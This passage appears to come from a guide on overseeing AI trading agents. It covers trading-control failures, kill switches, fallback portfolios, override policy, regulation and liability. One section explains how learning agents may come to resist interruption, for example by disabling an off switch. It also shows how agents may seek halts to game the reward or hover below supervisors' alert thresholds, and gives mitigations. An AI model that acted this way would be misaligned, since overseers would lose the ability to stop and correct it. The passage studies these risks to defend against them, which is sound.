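The people monitoring for this did not stop it. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to escalate 284 alerts. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, a second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

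Better settings would have prevented most of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The firm had also loosened another control when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and never checked whether the new level was still appropriate. A temporary change to a limit should therefore expire automatically. The PRA had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018, and the two regulators fined it a total of GBP 61.6 million.

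The hedge fund firm Two Sigma knew that weaknesses in its investment models left them open to unauthorized changes, and an employee altered more than a dozen of them. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma had agreed to pay USD 90 million in penalties for failing to address known vulnerabilities, for related supervisory failures, and for separately violating a whistleblower protection rule. The firm had already repaid USD 165 million to the affected funds and accounts. A trained policy is easy to alter in the same way because it is a file of numbers, and a small change to them leaves no visible trace. The daily replay would catch such a change, as long as nobody who can edit the live policy can also edit the locked copy.

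### What stopping leaves behind

A kill switch cancels an algorithm's open orders and prevents it from sending more. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires EU firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still owned billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. Citigroup had sold 24 times what its trader intended by the time its selling stopped. If a supervisor stops the example account's agent halfway through a rebalance, the account may have sold EUR 5 million of bonds without buying any shares.

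The harder decision is what to do with the portfolio. In the simulation of early 2020 described earlier, the account cut equity to 40% but still hit its 15% halt at the close on 16 March. It was then worth EUR 84.9 million, with 37% in shares. The table compares four responses at that close. It uses the S&P 500 to represent the equity fund and assumes flat bond prices, no costs and no trades afterwards. The index reached its low on 23 March and passed its February peak on 18 August.

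| Response | Equity after the response | Account on 23 March, EUR million | Account on 18 August, EUR million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the holdings | 37% | 82.9 | 98.1 |
| Return to the 40% equity floor | 40% | 82.7 | 99.1 |
| Move to the 60/40 benchmark | 60% | 81.7 | 106.3 |
| Sell everything | 0% | 84.9 | 84.9 |

Compared with a freeze, selling everything would have left the account EUR 2 million better off at the low but EUR 13 million worse off by August. It would also have broken the mandate's limits on shares and cash. But a frozen account still bears market risk, and markets do not always recover so quickly. After 9 October 2008, the S&P 500 fell another 26% before its low in March 2009. A frozen account with the same holdings would have lost about EUR 8 million more.

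The benchmark looks best in the table only because shares recovered. On 16 March it would have far exceeded the VaR limit. A better fallback is the permitted allocation closest to the benchmark. This is 60/40 in calm markets and 40/60 in a crisis, when the equity floor overrides the VaR limit. The program that checks the agent's orders can calculate it without using anything the agent has learned.

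The right response also depends on the reason for stopping. If staff suspect a wrong price or a software fault, they should freeze the account first, because moving it to the fallback might rely on the same wrong price. If the agent has an edge of 1% a year, a one-day freeze costs about EUR 4,000 in expected return. If nobody has found the cause after two days, staff should move the account to the fallback. If the drawdown limit triggered the halt and the data are sound, they can move it immediately. Only the trustees can decide to sell everything.

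Because a short freeze does little harm, the portfolio manager, the risk manager and the compliance officer should each be able to order one alone. Restarting should require two people, at least one of whom had no part in building the agent, and a written account of what went wrong. All three should also practise stopping the agent on an ordinary day and time how long it takes. If an outside company supplies the agent, ESMA expects the asset manager to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA also says a firm should consider retesting after changes to "kill switch logic".

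### Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped

If people repeatedly stop an agent while it is learning, the interruptions become part of its experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) worked out when this leads an agent to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the off switch, or to seek them. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when left alone.

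The answer depends on the learning algorithm. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Q-learning and a related method called Sarsa move Q, their estimate of an action's value, towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Suppose that half the time when the agent holds 70% in shares, a supervisor cuts the holding to 40% the next day. The agent's estimated value is 10 for its own best next action and 6 for the supervisor's. Q-learning uses 10 every time, so the interventions don't affect its estimate of the value of holding 70%. Sarsa uses 10 half the time and 6 the other half, which averages 8. A Sarsa agent therefore learns a lower value for holding 70% than it would without the supervisor, and may start to avoid it.

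Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to use the action the agent would have chosen if nobody had stepped in. Neither their proof nor Langlois and Everitt's result covers a supervisor who always forbids the same action.

PPO, the algorithm behind most of the agents described so far, learns from the rewards that followed each decision, so it is exposed to the same problem as ordinary Sarsa. A developer can reduce the problem by ending the training sequence at the interruption and using the critic's prediction in place of the rewards that would have followed.

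An agent can also learn to seek a halt if the simulator is badly designed. Suppose the simulator ends an episode at a 15% drawdown and gives no reward afterwards. The agent's account is down 14%, and its expected loss over the rest of the episode is another 2%. Losing 1% quickly triggers the halt and avoids the remaining loss, which improves the agent's score by 1 point. The pension fund gains nothing, since its money is still invested. The simulation should therefore continue after a halt and count the fallback portfolio's returns towards the reward.

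Safe interruptibility isn't always desirable in a trading account. The trustees want the agent to avoid a 15% drawdown, so it should learn from being halted at that level. They don't want it to learn which holdings tend to draw a supervisor's scrutiny, because it might then keep its positions just below every alert threshold. Developers can meet both aims by simulating the mandate's fixed limits in training and excluding supervisors' interventions from the training data.

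In live trading, the theory matters for agents that keep learning while they trade and for those that developers retrain on their live records. An agent with frozen parameters learns nothing from being stopped, and one that can only output three portfolio weights cannot disable an off switch.

### When the override is the mistake

People can make an automated failure worse. During Knight's 45-minute failure, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. According to the SEC, this activated the old code on those servers, and they began sending unwanted orders too. Citigroup's trader overrode 646 correct warnings. In August 2007, many managers of computer-driven funds cut their positions after three days of losses and missed part of the next day's rebound.

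These cases don't show how often overrides do harm, because regulators don't publish orders about overrides that worked. A rough calculation shows why the harm might be frequent. Suppose an agent is faulty in one month out of 100, and its supervisor stops it in 80% of the faulty months and 10% of the sound ones. Over 10,000 months, the supervisor stops a faulty agent 80 times and a sound one 990 times, so more than nine in ten stops are mistakes.

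If each stop moves the account from 65% to 60% equity for a month and then back, the trades cost EUR 10,000. If the agent has an edge of 1% a year, the account also gives up about EUR 83,000 in expected return. The stops are worthwhile overall only if each justified stop saves more than about EUR 1.2 million. Stopping a runaway program could save that much in minutes, but stopping an agent after a disappointing quarter probably wouldn't.

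Firms should tie overrides to evidence that staff can check quickly. A wrong price, a failed replay or a breach of the mandate should be enough to stop the agent. Staff who are merely uncomfortable with a trade should ask about it, and perhaps impose a one-day freeze while someone finds the answer. After each override, the firm should keep the agent running without placing its trades, and record what it would have done. One month's comparison is weak evidence, but a record of 30 overrides can at least show whether the same person keeps stopping the agent for the same bad reason.

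### Who answers for the agent

In the EU, a firm that uses another company's trading algorithm remains fully responsible for it. RTS 6 requires the firm to assess and validate its algorithms every year. The risk management function leads this work, the internal audit function reviews it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it, MiFID II, specifically addresses AI, but ESMA recommends that national supervisors check how the yearly validation deals with AI.

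Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and stay in contact with people who know the details. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, but it doesn't prescribe a method. For the example account, a compliance officer should at least be able to describe what the agent observes, what it maximizes, which limits it can't exceed, and how it behaved in a simulation of the March 2020 crash. This is much more realistic than expecting the officer to explain every parameter in the network.

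The EU's AI Act adds little for now. According to ESMA in February 2026, the Act doesn't classify AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, the category with the strictest obligations for permitted systems, although the list of such uses is reviewed each year. A system that interacts directly with the public may have to meet transparency rules, but an agent that only sends portfolio weights to another program has no such contact.

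FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, the report's suggested safeguards for AI agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The last of these is awkward for American brokers. In an earlier post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, listed agents that execute trades among the types that firms were beginning to explore.

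The suggestion is non-binding and concerns agents built on generative AI. It is sound advice for an office assistant that has no reason to trade, but taken literally, it would rule out any agent whose job is trading. The example account still comes close to following it, because its agent only outputs target weights. A separate program holds the broker's password, checks the weights and creates the orders. Giving the agent that password would remove this protection for very little benefit to the firm.

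Responsibility is least settled for retail customers. *What happens to your money* (2026), by the financial comparison site Finder, reviews the terms of five American platforms that offer AI trading agents and reports that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood, for example, doesn't supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, but it requires a separately funded account, which caps losses, and notifies the customer of every trade. Insurance against a broker's failure doesn't cover an agent's bad trades.

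On 23 June 2026, seven members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about such services (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes any of the broker's duties, what liability the agent's developer bears, and when a developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC requires order-size limits, approval procedures or transaction logs. They requested answers by 31 July, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported no public reply as of 13 August.

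Professional investors can also dispute who is responsible for an agent's losses, usually as a matter of contract. In *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*, in the High Court in London, an investment firm sued a client for about USD 3 million in unpaid fees. The client had let a computer system called K1 trade its money and had lost more than USD 20 million in a single day in February 2018. It counterclaimed for about USD 23 million, alleging that the firm had misrepresented what K1 could do and how thoroughly it had been tested. The court's 2020 ruling dealt with security for legal costs, so it didn't decide who was responsible for the losses. Trustees who hire an agent's supplier can leave less open to dispute by attaching to the contract the test results, the version of the policy and the conditions for stopping the agent.
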